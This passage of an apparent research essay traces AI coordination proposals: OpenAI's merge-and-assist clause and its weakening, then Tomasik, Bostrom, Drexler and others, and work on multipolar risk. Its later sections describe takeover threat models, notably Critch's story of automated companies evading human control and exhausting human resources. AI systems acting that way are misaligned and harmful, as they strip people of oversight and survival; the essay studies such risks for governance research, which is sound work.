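| Nobody | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 81% |
| OpenAI only | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 86% |
| All four | 1 | No rival | 1 | 95% |

OpenAI's departure doubles A's safety level here because OpenAI was in second place. If its help also raised A's capability to 1, A's lead would be 0.3 and its safety 0.6. But if OpenAI had been last, its departure alone would have made no difference, because A would still have had the same closest rival. One company's promise therefore matters most when that company is the leader's closest rival.

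If every laboratory makes the promise, the race may start earlier, because the first to reach a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years would get the help of all the others. Laboratories might hurry to reach that point and leave safety for later. On the other hand, only a developer that the others considered careful would get their help, which gives every laboratory a reason to look careful and perhaps to be careful. Hurrying at that stage would also be safer than hurrying at the end, if the systems that exist two years before AGI cannot yet cause a disaster.

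The clause contains no rule for what happens after A succeeds. It does not require A to give its helpers a vote, access to the system or a share of the proceeds, and it sets no date when they may compete again. OpenAI could demand such terms in its agreement with A, but would have to do so before handing over its people and discoveries. If it demanded too much, A might refuse the help, and the race would go on.

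OpenAI does address power elsewhere in the Charter. It commits to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This promise binds OpenAI, but not A unless A has adopted the whole Charter. It also conflicts with the merge-and-assist clause if AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. On a strict reading, OpenAI could not help any project that was likely to dominate the world, so it might have to refuse the project that met the clause's trigger. A looser reading would let OpenAI help as long as A used its dominance for everyone's benefit. The word "unduly" allows either reading, and OpenAI did not say which promise would take priority.

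OpenAI's leaders did think one effort might end up with everything. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2020 that if OpenAI succeeded, it could perhaps "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is the region that can be reached without travelling faster than light. He thought it was "for sure not okay" for one group of investors to have that. To prevent this, OpenAI had adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, which limited what investors could earn and left the rest to the nonprofit. The cap dealt with who would get the money, but a single organization could still control the technology.

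In May 2025 OpenAI gave its reason for removing those caps. A forum discussion, *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs*, quotes its explanation that the structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it wanted to raise money more easily. Still, the explanation fits Altman's remark of 2020, and it would explain why OpenAI was willing in 2018 to help somebody else win. If one project was going to dominate anyway, making sure it was a careful one mattered more than keeping several projects in competition.

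### The Microsoft veto and the talks with Anthropic

OpenAI may have weakened the promise just over a year after making it. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. Fortune (2026) reports that they obtained hundreds of pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a leading researcher at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

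*OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the reporters' account of OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found an added provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and got another colleague to confirm it. Altman told the reporters that he didn't remember this.

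Amodei, the source of this story, is a competitor with a grievance, but had notes, and the provision was in a written contract. Even with a veto on mergers, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise by no longer training its own models and lending its researchers to another laboratory. Tech Brew's summary of the investigation describes the clause as a duty to donate OpenAI's resources to the rival, which Microsoft would also have had good reason to resist. OpenAI had made the promise on behalf of humanity, but after 2019 an investor could block a merger, the strongest version of that promise.

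A separate condition in the deal might have made it easier to hand AGI over. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI existed. That condition appeared to end on 27 April 2026. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (Exame, 2026) reports that, under the new terms, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whether or not anyone builds AGI. If OpenAI gave up its own effort before then, Microsoft could keep using what OpenAI had already built. It is not clear whether the merger veto survived.

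OpenAI came closest to a merger in November 2023. Its board dismissed Altman, who returned within days, and during the crisis the directors reportedly approached Anthropic about combining the two companies. One of OpenAI's founders later described merger talks under oath, according to the headline of The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. As far as anyone has reported, the directors did not invoke the clause. It would not have fit the situation well, because it applies only when another project is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, whereas the approach came out of a fight over OpenAI's leadership. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would honour the promise, though it suggests that a board with the authority to run the company could at least open such talks quickly.

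Farrow and Marantz also point to a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". They suggest that, under the Charter, OpenAI should arguably have stopped competing then and started working with others. This reads the clause too broadly, because Altman was describing the progress of AI in general. Even if AGI was near, OpenAI had promised to step aside only for a rival that was going to reach it first.

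### What is left of the promise

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In one of these changes, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter, including the merge-and-assist clause, as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

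Not For Private Gain is a campaign by critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee. They welcomed the concession but thought the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. They also note that OpenAI risks legal action if it disregards the requirements of the attorneys general. The promise therefore has some force, because a state official could object if OpenAI abandoned the Charter, but a rival that thought it had met the trigger probably couldn't sue to make OpenAI help. The campaigners asked OpenAI to disclose how it would implement the clause.

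The new structure also makes it more expensive for OpenAI to stop competing. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when the whole company is valued at $500 billion. It will get more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion. A company that had stopped competing would be very unlikely to reach that value. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive favours speed in general. It must also count against invoking the clause, because the foundation that would receive the shares chooses the company's directors.

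Shareholders could not easily remove a board that decided to honour the promise. Removing directors takes a two-thirds vote, and if votes are proportional to shares and the foundation backs the board, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for removal. Shareholders also cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, so the board would have some time to act. But when the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so few of them were free to consider only the mission.

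*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, is a new statement of what guides OpenAI's work, and it does not include the clause. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or alignment problems before OpenAI proceeds with its own work. This cooperation is very different from the clause's, because several developers slow down together for a while and none has to give up. Altman also writes that a handful of companies could gain power through superintelligence, and that it would be much better for people to hold that power in a decentralized way.

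Euronews (2026) prematurely reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside. Altman did not say in the new statement that it replaced the Charter, and on 16 August 2026 the Charter was still on the company's website with the clause in it. But OpenAI now had two accounts of its principles, and only the older one included the promise. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides what the company does.

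OpenAI's more recent proposals also assume that several developers will continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also write that, from a commercial point of view, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In 2018, OpenAI treated competition in the late stages of development mainly as a danger, and was prepared to stop competing to reduce it.

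### The five questions

Any number of developers may build AGI under the clause. Once one of them qualifies for help, each developer that has made the promise stops competing, and the others may continue. The clause excludes only OpenAI and sets no penalty for anyone who continues. The project that receives the help controls the result, on whatever terms it has agreed with OpenAI. The values are the project's own, provided that OpenAI judges them close enough to its aim of benefiting everyone. There is no limit on how long OpenAI must stand aside, but it can drop the promise before a project qualifies, subject now to the attorneys general.

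OpenAI's founders were not aiming at a singleton. They feared one, whether Hassabis or Musk controlled it, and Brockman thought that many roughly equal agents might restrain each other. Nor would the clause have produced a singleton if only one company had adopted it, since that company's withdrawal would have left all the others in place. But if every leading developer had adopted it, and AGI had brought a decisive strategic advantage, the result would have been a singleton in the narrow sense, with fewer safeguards than the Baruch Plan. Baruch at least proposed an international authority with plants spread among many countries, while the four laboratories would have handed everything to one of them and relied on their own judgment of its character.

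## Coordination proposals that kept many independent powers

If every laboratory had adopted OpenAI's clause, the race would have ended with one laboratory left to finish alone. Other writers of the period looked for ways to cooperate while letting every party keep some power. They disagreed about how strong the rules between the parties had to be, and some still hoped for a world government in the long run.

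### Trading instead of fighting

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI, with the winner free to impose its values on the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the animal suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

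They could make a deal instead. If the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, the welfarists might remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some copies of everything and add robot animals that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this result at about 60. Each would then be certain of getting more than it could expect from fighting.

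Neither side has to respect the other's values for this to work. Both gain because each gives up what matters least to it, so the gains shrink as their values become more directly opposed. Some parties would refuse any deal. Someone who values physical matter in proportion to the square of the amount they control would value half the universe only a quarter as much as all of it, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. Tomasik thought such parties were rare.

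The terms depend on each side's chance of winning a fight. Tomasik applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, then on his illustrative curve of what the two sides could achieve, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both gain, but the stronger side gets most of what it wants, and Tomasik admits that such bargains follow the rule that "might makes right". A group with no chance of winning has nothing to trade, though Bostrom's common good principle would still give it a share.

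Tomasik's argument supports a future with many values more clearly than one with many powers. He allows that the future may contain many agents who trade, but also that one agent may win the race and take everything. One way he suggests factions could divide up space is to agree on a single compromise "payload" and spread it everywhere. Every faction's values would then survive, but the factions might have no independent power left.

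### Whether the deal needs an enforcer

A deal that benefits both sides can still collapse if one of them gains more by breaking it. In the evenly matched example, keeping the deal is worth 60. If one side could secretly resume work shortly before the end and raise its chance of winning to 80%, cheating would be worth 80. Without a penalty, the deal is safe only if cheating can't raise either side's chance above 60%. A global enforcer, such as a world government, could punish cheating but isn't always necessary, because a rival who notices the cheating early enough can resume racing and remove most of the advantage.

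Tomasik took hope from this kind of retaliation. He compared the race to control the first AGI to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but pointed out that the parties can reward or punish each other at many steps along the way. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the successful strategies started by cooperating and then answered each defection with another, without an institution to enforce cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) uses similar reasoning to recommend helping groups with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless they prove uncooperative.

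Reciprocity stops working when one party no longer needs anything from the others. Tomasik recognized this, and wrote that the trades he proposed depend on robust ways to make and keep agreements. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts, but he thought such mechanisms would be much harder to provide in the "wild west" of AI development, especially if one faction ended up controlling everything.

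Tomasik sketched one arrangement without a central enforcer. Distant galaxies might agree to a compromise and exchange inspectors, but a galaxy that broke the agreement could destroy the inspectors. He thought it might work better if each galaxy contained a proportionate balance of the factions, so that they could keep each other in check locally. The nearest equivalent on Earth would be for each laboratory to include its rivals' representatives, who could stop its work. The weakness is that one faction might overpower the others in one place before anyone elsewhere could respond.

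Tomasik wanted more enforcement in relations between states. Besides hoping for global unification, he recommended stronger international institutions, better treaties and better verification. He also wanted people to become less nationalistic, because Americans and Chinese would have no reason to race if neither cared which government won. That indifference corresponds to zero enmity in the 2013 race model.

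Tomasik cited a discouraging finding from Ted Greenwood in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted when it signed and could develop while the agreement lasted. States may therefore have agreed mostly to limits that required them to give up little, whereas a limit on superintelligence could require the leader to give up a great deal. Tomasik also mentioned bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes, but none of these weapons would have given its owner control of the world.

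His kind of cooperation can therefore work without a global enforcer as long as the parties are roughly equal in power and can see what the others are doing, but it is most likely to fail when one of them is about to win.

### How openness changes the race

OpenAI's founders had presented openness, including publishing research, partly as a way to keep any one developer from dominating AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI, but that researchers inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about how open the field should be.

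Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017) examined the consequences of releasing code and ideas as soon as practicable. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier and the leader's advantage shrinks. For example, a developer with an eight-month lead can spend the six months needed to make an otherwise finished AI safe and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to two months, a developer that stops to do this work is overtaken.

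The same applies to precautions that make a system less capable. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead might accept that handicap for a while, but a developer in a close race would lose if it did.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to coordinate. This is the earlier worry about extra projects, except that openness increases their number without anyone founding a new laboratory.

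Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of advanced AI, but if somebody does monopolize them, it might be a smaller group than it would have been otherwise. Bostrom shows why with a simple model. Suppose building AI takes five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of having each one within a certain period, while a team of ten has a 65% chance. If everyone works in secret, the team has about a 12% chance of having all five, and the lone researcher has one chance in 100,000. If four of the ideas are already public, those chances rise to 65% and 10%.

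The lone researcher still needs a computer that can run the system. Openness favours existing governments and rich companies if the bottleneck is hardware, because they can buy more of it, but favours small groups if the bottleneck is a last clever idea. Bostrom did not know which would be true. In 2026, the leading developers depend on enormous data centres, which suggests that hardware matters a great deal and that openness would probably help large organizations catch up more than it would help a few people working alone.

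### Fewer winners, but also less coordination

Bostrom treated the chance of a singleton separately from the chance that a small group captures the future. A singleton might let many people shape the future together, so someone can oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. He thought openness made both less likely. He described the lower chance of capture as attractive, but wrote that making a singleton less likely "might be catastrophic".

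One of his reasons was that attack may be much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer an organism that devastates the natural environment, and protection were too expensive, somebody in a world with many independent powers would probably release it, perhaps by accident or as part of a blackmail attempt. The same could happen with cyberweapons, drones or a technology not yet imagined. The risk would grow with the number of powers that had access to the technology.

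His other reason was economic. Owners of digital workers would have an incentive to keep copying them until one more copy earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. If these workers can suffer, a vast number of them could live very badly. If one country passed laws to protect them, the work could easily move abroad, because software can migrate much faster than people. Global rules could prevent this where separate national laws might not.

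Bostrom also doubted that having many AIs would keep any one of them in check, which is what Greg Brockman of OpenAI had hoped in 2016. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. If the AIs were copies or close variants of one system, they might all have the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because developers can reuse each other's code. The AIs might also interact in ways that no one predicted, as even very simple algorithms did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010.

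In the more hopeful picture, AIs compete for human customers as companies do, and none is strong enough to seize control. But companies operate under a state that enforces the law. Bostrom thought that without a comparable power over the AIs, humans might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by allying with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

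His recommendations were much less drastic than this analysis might suggest. He favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, but was more cautious about sharing code and scientific ideas, at least in the final stages. He also suggested that developers own shares in each other, run joint research ventures and pledge to collaborate. A trusted neutral third party could monitor their progress, help them coordinate at key moments and perhaps settle disputes. None of these measures requires developers to merge. The neutral party would also fill a gap in OpenAI's later clause, which didn't specify who would judge which developer was ahead.

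Bostrom was willing to work with several developers before superintelligence arrived, but he did not want a fragmented world afterwards. He suggested that a developer with a large lead could run a slower, safer system for a while and use the time to achieve global coordination, for instance by forming a singleton, which could permanently keep less desirable AI from taking over. In a note, he added that a close race looks better to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since it makes the benefits more likely to spread widely.

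### An international regulator that starts weak

Other proposals from 2018 dealt with AI that governments already had to regulate. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) addressed self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, data mining and political advertising. They feared that countries would write conflicting rules, so they proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization to coordinate national rules. It would bring together governments, companies and academics, but would not build AI itself.

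Proposals that kept many independent powers had to rely on either hard or soft law. In the definition they adopt, hard law is binding and precise, or can become precise through later rulings, and gives a third party authority to interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Hard law makes promises more credible, but states give up more sovereignty and find it harder to adapt when circumstances change.

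Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought the organization should begin as an informal body that issued guidelines, recommendations and standards. They reasoned that nobody yet knew which problems AI would cause, that states would not easily hand over decisions about weapons, and that negotiating a binding treaty would take too long. They wanted to start before countries settled on different policies that would be politically difficult to reverse.

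They did not expect soft law to be enough forever. AI could shift power between countries, which would give governments strong reasons to cheat, and violations would be hard to detect without much technical expertise. In the long run, they wrote, powerful collective oversight and enforcement would probably be indispensable. To show how an institution can become more formal, they cited the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an informal arrangement that gradually became the World Trade Organization. They also noted that some informal bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, succeed because they stay informal.

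The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes seven models for new organizations, including one that coordinates policy and another that enforces standards or restrictions. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organization would begin by coordinating policy and might later turn to enforcement. Even then, it would regulate many AI developers, and states would keep their own laboratories. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, an international authority would have owned the dangerous plants.

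The timetable of these proposals may not suit superintelligence, though. An organization can take decades to move from guidelines to binding law if its subject changes slowly. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in a year, states would have to rely on whatever enforcement already existed. Starting with weak rules is a reasonable way to get governments to join, but it leaves the hardest negotiation until later, when one government may have much more to lose.

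### Talking about a race

States can also make cooperation harder by the way they talk about AI. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the growing habit of describing AI development as a race. The description had some basis, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that both the race and the talk about it could encourage people to neglect safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. They asked what researchers could do about this and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

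In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, talk alone could start a race. With the payoffs in their example, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will hold back too. If a year of speeches about winning the AI race lowers the state's estimate from 20% to 10%, it then does better by racing, even though neither country's technology or interests have changed.

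Tomasik had worried about something similar in 2013. A friend warned him that writing about an AI arms race might make governments start one sooner. He decided to publish anyway, partly because the idea was already in popular films and partly because governments can't negotiate limits on a danger they don't know about. He also thought governments would be more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades in advance. The two positions are compatible because a writer can explain the dangers of a race without telling readers that their country has to win it.

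Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument is about how to keep rivals from becoming enemies, and it assumes there will still be rivals. In the terms of the 2013 model, they wanted to lower enmity but did not propose changing the number of teams. They also did not propose an institution.

### An agenda without a chosen end state

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of Bostrom's co-authors, argued in a 2017 talk in Boston that AI would transform international politics and might pose existential risks. He called for research on "AI grand strategy", which would examine humanity's highest interests along with the behaviour of states. In August 2018 he set out its questions in detail in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*.

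Dafoe's agenda does not recommend either a singleton or a lasting balance of powers. Its part on "ideal governance" asks what humanity would choose to do if it could cooperate well enough. His list of extreme risks includes both the possibility that AI could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove and the possibility that competition could gradually wear away human values. Anyone who sacrificed a value to gain an advantage would put pressure on everyone else to do the same.

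Dafoe thought AI was in some ways harder to control through international agreements than other technologies, but that states might cooperate unusually well if they came to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk and cooperation as enormously beneficial. He suggested research on whether third parties could set standards, verify compliance and enforce agreements. Such third parties could supervise many independent powers or be the first step towards a single authority. Dafoe left this open, so his agenda is evidence that a prominent researcher in the field had not assumed a singleton, but not that he had rejected one.

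### Drexler and the larger prize

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, came closest to describing a safe world with many powers. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019, just after the other proposals considered here, but he had already presented some of its ideas in talks. In 2018 he spoke about "Paretotopian" goals, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which aim for futures that leave every party much better off.

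Drexler argued that AI could increase resources so much that powers would have far less reason to fight over their shares. Suppose two powers each have half the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its resources equally. With no growth, a power gains one doubling by taking everything and nothing by sharing. If AI multiplies the total by 1,000, sharing it equally gives each power about ten doublings, and taking everything gives one of them about eleven. Trying to take everything is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 91%, assuming that failure leaves the attacker where it started.

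This is a stronger incentive to share than in Tomasik's example, where the deal raised each side's result only from 50 to 60. But the incentive depends on what the powers want. A government that cares about its share of the world still has only half after a peaceful division, however rich it becomes. Fear can also cause a conflict neither side wants, since a power that would be content to share may attack if it suspects its rival would not be. Drexler's argument therefore works best when each side can see that the other has no quick way to win.

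His report gave a technical reason to think such a world was possible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mostly pictured superintelligence as one agent with goals of its own. Drexler expected it to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, with some doing the tasks involved in improving AI. People could ask one system for a plan, have others look for faults in it, and decide for themselves whether to carry it out. Different people and organizations could use the services for different purposes.

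Drexler also argued that a well-prepared world with very capable defences could withstand a rogue superintelligent agent that appeared later. If he was right, a single defector could not destroy everyone, and the strictest global enforcement might be unnecessary. That enforcement would still be needed if attack turned out to be much easier than defence, as Bostrom feared. Drexler's approach also doesn't prevent one government from owning nearly all the AI services and using them to dominate the other powers, even if none of the services has ambitions of its own.

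### Who would build, and who would hold control

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Dafoe did not propose a specific arrangement. The other four proposals answer the five questions as follows:

| Proposal | How many may build? | Who is excluded? | Who controls the result? | How long does it last? | Whose values does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik's compromise | Any number | Parties with nothing to trade | The parties, or one AI that serves them all | As long as the parties can hold each other to it | Each party's, in proportion to its power |
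| Bostrom's partial openness | Several | Nobody | Each developer, perhaps with a neutral monitor | No fixed term | Everyone's, if developers keep their pledges |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organization | Any number | Nobody at first, though later rules might ban some uses | Developers, under national and international rules | No fixed term, with stricter rules later | Those of its members, after wide consultation |
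| Drexler's services | Many | Nobody, though defences would stop attackers | Many owners and users | No fixed term | Those of every party that shares the gains |

Unlike the AI Nanny and the strongest versions of Bostrom's joint project, none of these proposals gives the result to one project from the beginning. But only Drexler's makes a lasting division of power central to keeping the world safe. Several of the others accepted many powers in the short term but were unsure that the arrangement could last. Tomasik allowed a single compromise AI, Bostrom thought that too little global coordination could be disastrous, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected to need a much stronger organization eventually.

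A recent proposal is closer to these plans than to OpenAI's clause. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei published in September 2026, calls for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic, the company he leads, committed to the first step on its own. Under this plan, several developers could continue, each would keep control of what it built, and nobody would have to decide which of them deserved to win. The second and third steps are the hardest to put into practice, because a company can't control how fast its rivals move.

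### Rules strong enough to count as a singleton

A sceptic can object that a world of many powers cannot be safe without becoming a singleton. Under weak rules, somebody will eventually build a dangerous system or use AI to overpower everyone else, and rules strong enough to prevent this would make the powers a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. On this view, anyone who wanted such a world to be safe was proposing a singleton without using the word.

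The first half of the objection assumes that one defector can do irreparable harm. In Yudkowsky's milder scenario, a majority of well-designed AIs keeps the others in check, and in Drexler's, strong defences provide much of the protection. Ordinary laws and treaties might then be enough, as they are for many dangerous technologies, and the powers could leave many global problems unsolved. This reply depends on a forecast that harm from advanced AI can be contained in these ways, which nobody has shown.

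If a single defector can do irreparable harm, the objection is harder to answer. A treaty that covered only dangerous AI would leave its members free to quarrel over trade, borders and taxes, so it would not be a singleton even in the broad sense. But Bostrom's examples suggest that the treaty might not stay that narrow. Superintelligent AI could help people invent engineered organisms, cyberweapons and drones, each as hard to defend against as AI itself, and the treatment of digital workers would be a separate problem. States that regulated all of these effectively would come very close to forming Bostrom's broad singleton.

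They could still be independent powers. If ten equally strong states agree that any one that breaks the rules will be stopped by the other nine, no single body rules all ten. So the objection is right about the word, but these proposals are still not plans for one ruler.

The difference matters because people in a badly governed state would still have nine others to flee to or learn from. Bostrom's main worry about a singleton in 2005 was the loss of such outside checks. The nine might still agree on oppressive or mistaken rules, and a dissenting state would have nowhere to appeal. That danger is smaller if the rules cover only a few subjects.

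The ten states also have to remain roughly equal. If one of them used AI to become stronger than the other nine combined, it could ignore the rules whenever it chose. The members would have to stop any state from getting far ahead, as well as stopping dangerous systems. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice that the leader needs a lead comfortable enough to let it be careful. Developers can meet both needs only if they slow down together. The leader can then spend six months on safety without being overtaken, and the others don't have to trust it with a lead that could become permanent. But each has to be able to check that the others have slowed down.

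## What the classification does to the charge that multipolar risk was neglected

Keeping ten powers equally powerful would take research on how rival powers and their AI systems affect one another. Critics say that people worried about AI did too little of this research and mostly studied how to make one AI do what one person or organization wants. The early coordination proposals are a partial answer to this criticism, but how good an answer they are depends on what counts as attention to the problem.

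### One owner, one AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described people's use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single" delegation, one person, or one institution that acts like a person, gives tasks to one AI system. In "multi/multi" delegation, there are many of both. They found that technical research on catastrophic risks had concentrated on the single/single case. Of the five earlier agendas they compared with their own, dating from 2014 to 2018, four did not directly address AI that serves several parties. The exception, from 2015, came close to the subject in a section on law and ethics.

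Critch and Krueger thought this was a mistake because a single/single world would probably not last. Suppose a company builds the first powerful AI that reliably does what the company wants. Outsiders will want some control over it, and the founders may disagree about how to use it once they see what it can do. The company can make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis. It assumes that others have time to catch up, so it would fail if the first owner quickly gained a decisive strategic advantage and used it to stop them.

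Making each AI system safe by itself may not be enough if there are many of them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a language model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Each rule is good by itself, but when the two models had to make way together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

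This kind of failure should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict is harder to prevent, because two systems that faithfully serve rival owners may fight for the same reasons the owners would. Hammond and colleagues call such risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They give two innocent reasons for the neglect. In early 2025, groups of advanced AI agents were still rare or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, and researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making a single agent safe.

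Critch developed the worry into a story about human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the most automated ones begin trading mainly with each other. They also sell people many cheap goods, so nobody can easily show in court that they do harm. By the time people realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch tells the story three times with the same ending, changing which jobs go first and whether the banks keep up. Shutting down one company would not help, since another would take its place.

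The story has no probability attached, and it depends heavily on governments failing to act together. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with strict rules fall behind and then relax them. This is the sort of coordination problem Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve, so he and his critics partly feared the same thing.

### Accidents, misuse and the situation people are in

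The charge also has a version about policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that most discussions divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a faulty system or a person with bad intentions. But some harms come mainly from the situation people are in, and the danger would be much the same if any one of them acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called looking at risks this way a structural perspective.

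Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators learned that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Within a country, regulators and courts can relieve such pressure by holding every company to the same rules, but no authority can do that for states.

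Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized the policy debate in general and did not discuss singletons or superintelligence. Dafoe had written the 2018 research agenda and, with Bostrom, the 2016 policy paper, so this part of the charge came from someone close to the people it is usually aimed at.

An earlier complaint more directly criticized the expectation of one dominant AI. *Utopia in the Fog*, a blog post from about 2017, lists the groups then trying to make AI reliable and friendly, including research institutes in Oxford and Berkeley, but its author could name only three people who had studied futures with many agents: Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Andrés Gómez Emilsson. The author thought one research group, the Foundational Research Institute, had given the subject "a general nod".

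The post also compares 319 Amazon reviews of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with 30 of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of competing digital minds. That comparison is weak because Bostrom's book had been on sale for two years longer and has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. The list of names leaves out Tomasik's work on compromise between rival factions, though it would still have been short at twice the length.

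### Many AIs and many powers

These critics are not all talking about the same thing. A world can contain many AI systems and still have only one power in charge. A world government might run millions of AI agents, and two of its self-driving cars could still block the road while trying to make way for an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues think that agents with exactly the same goal will most often come from one owner who uses several of them for one task. There could also be few powerful AI systems but no single power in charge, if two rival states had one each.

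Most of the early coordination proposals were about powers, and dealt with who would build AI, who would control it and how to keep rivals from cutting corners. Even a perfect treaty between states would not solve the technical problem of how large numbers of AI agents behave together. A singleton would not remove that problem either, so anyone who hoped to avoid multipolar dangers by creating one still needed some of the research that the critics wanted.

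For the dangers among many powers, the charge of neglect can mean three different things:

- Nobody noticed that a multipolar world would be dangerous.
- Nobody worked to avoid the dangers.
- Nobody worked on making a multipolar world safe if it lasted.

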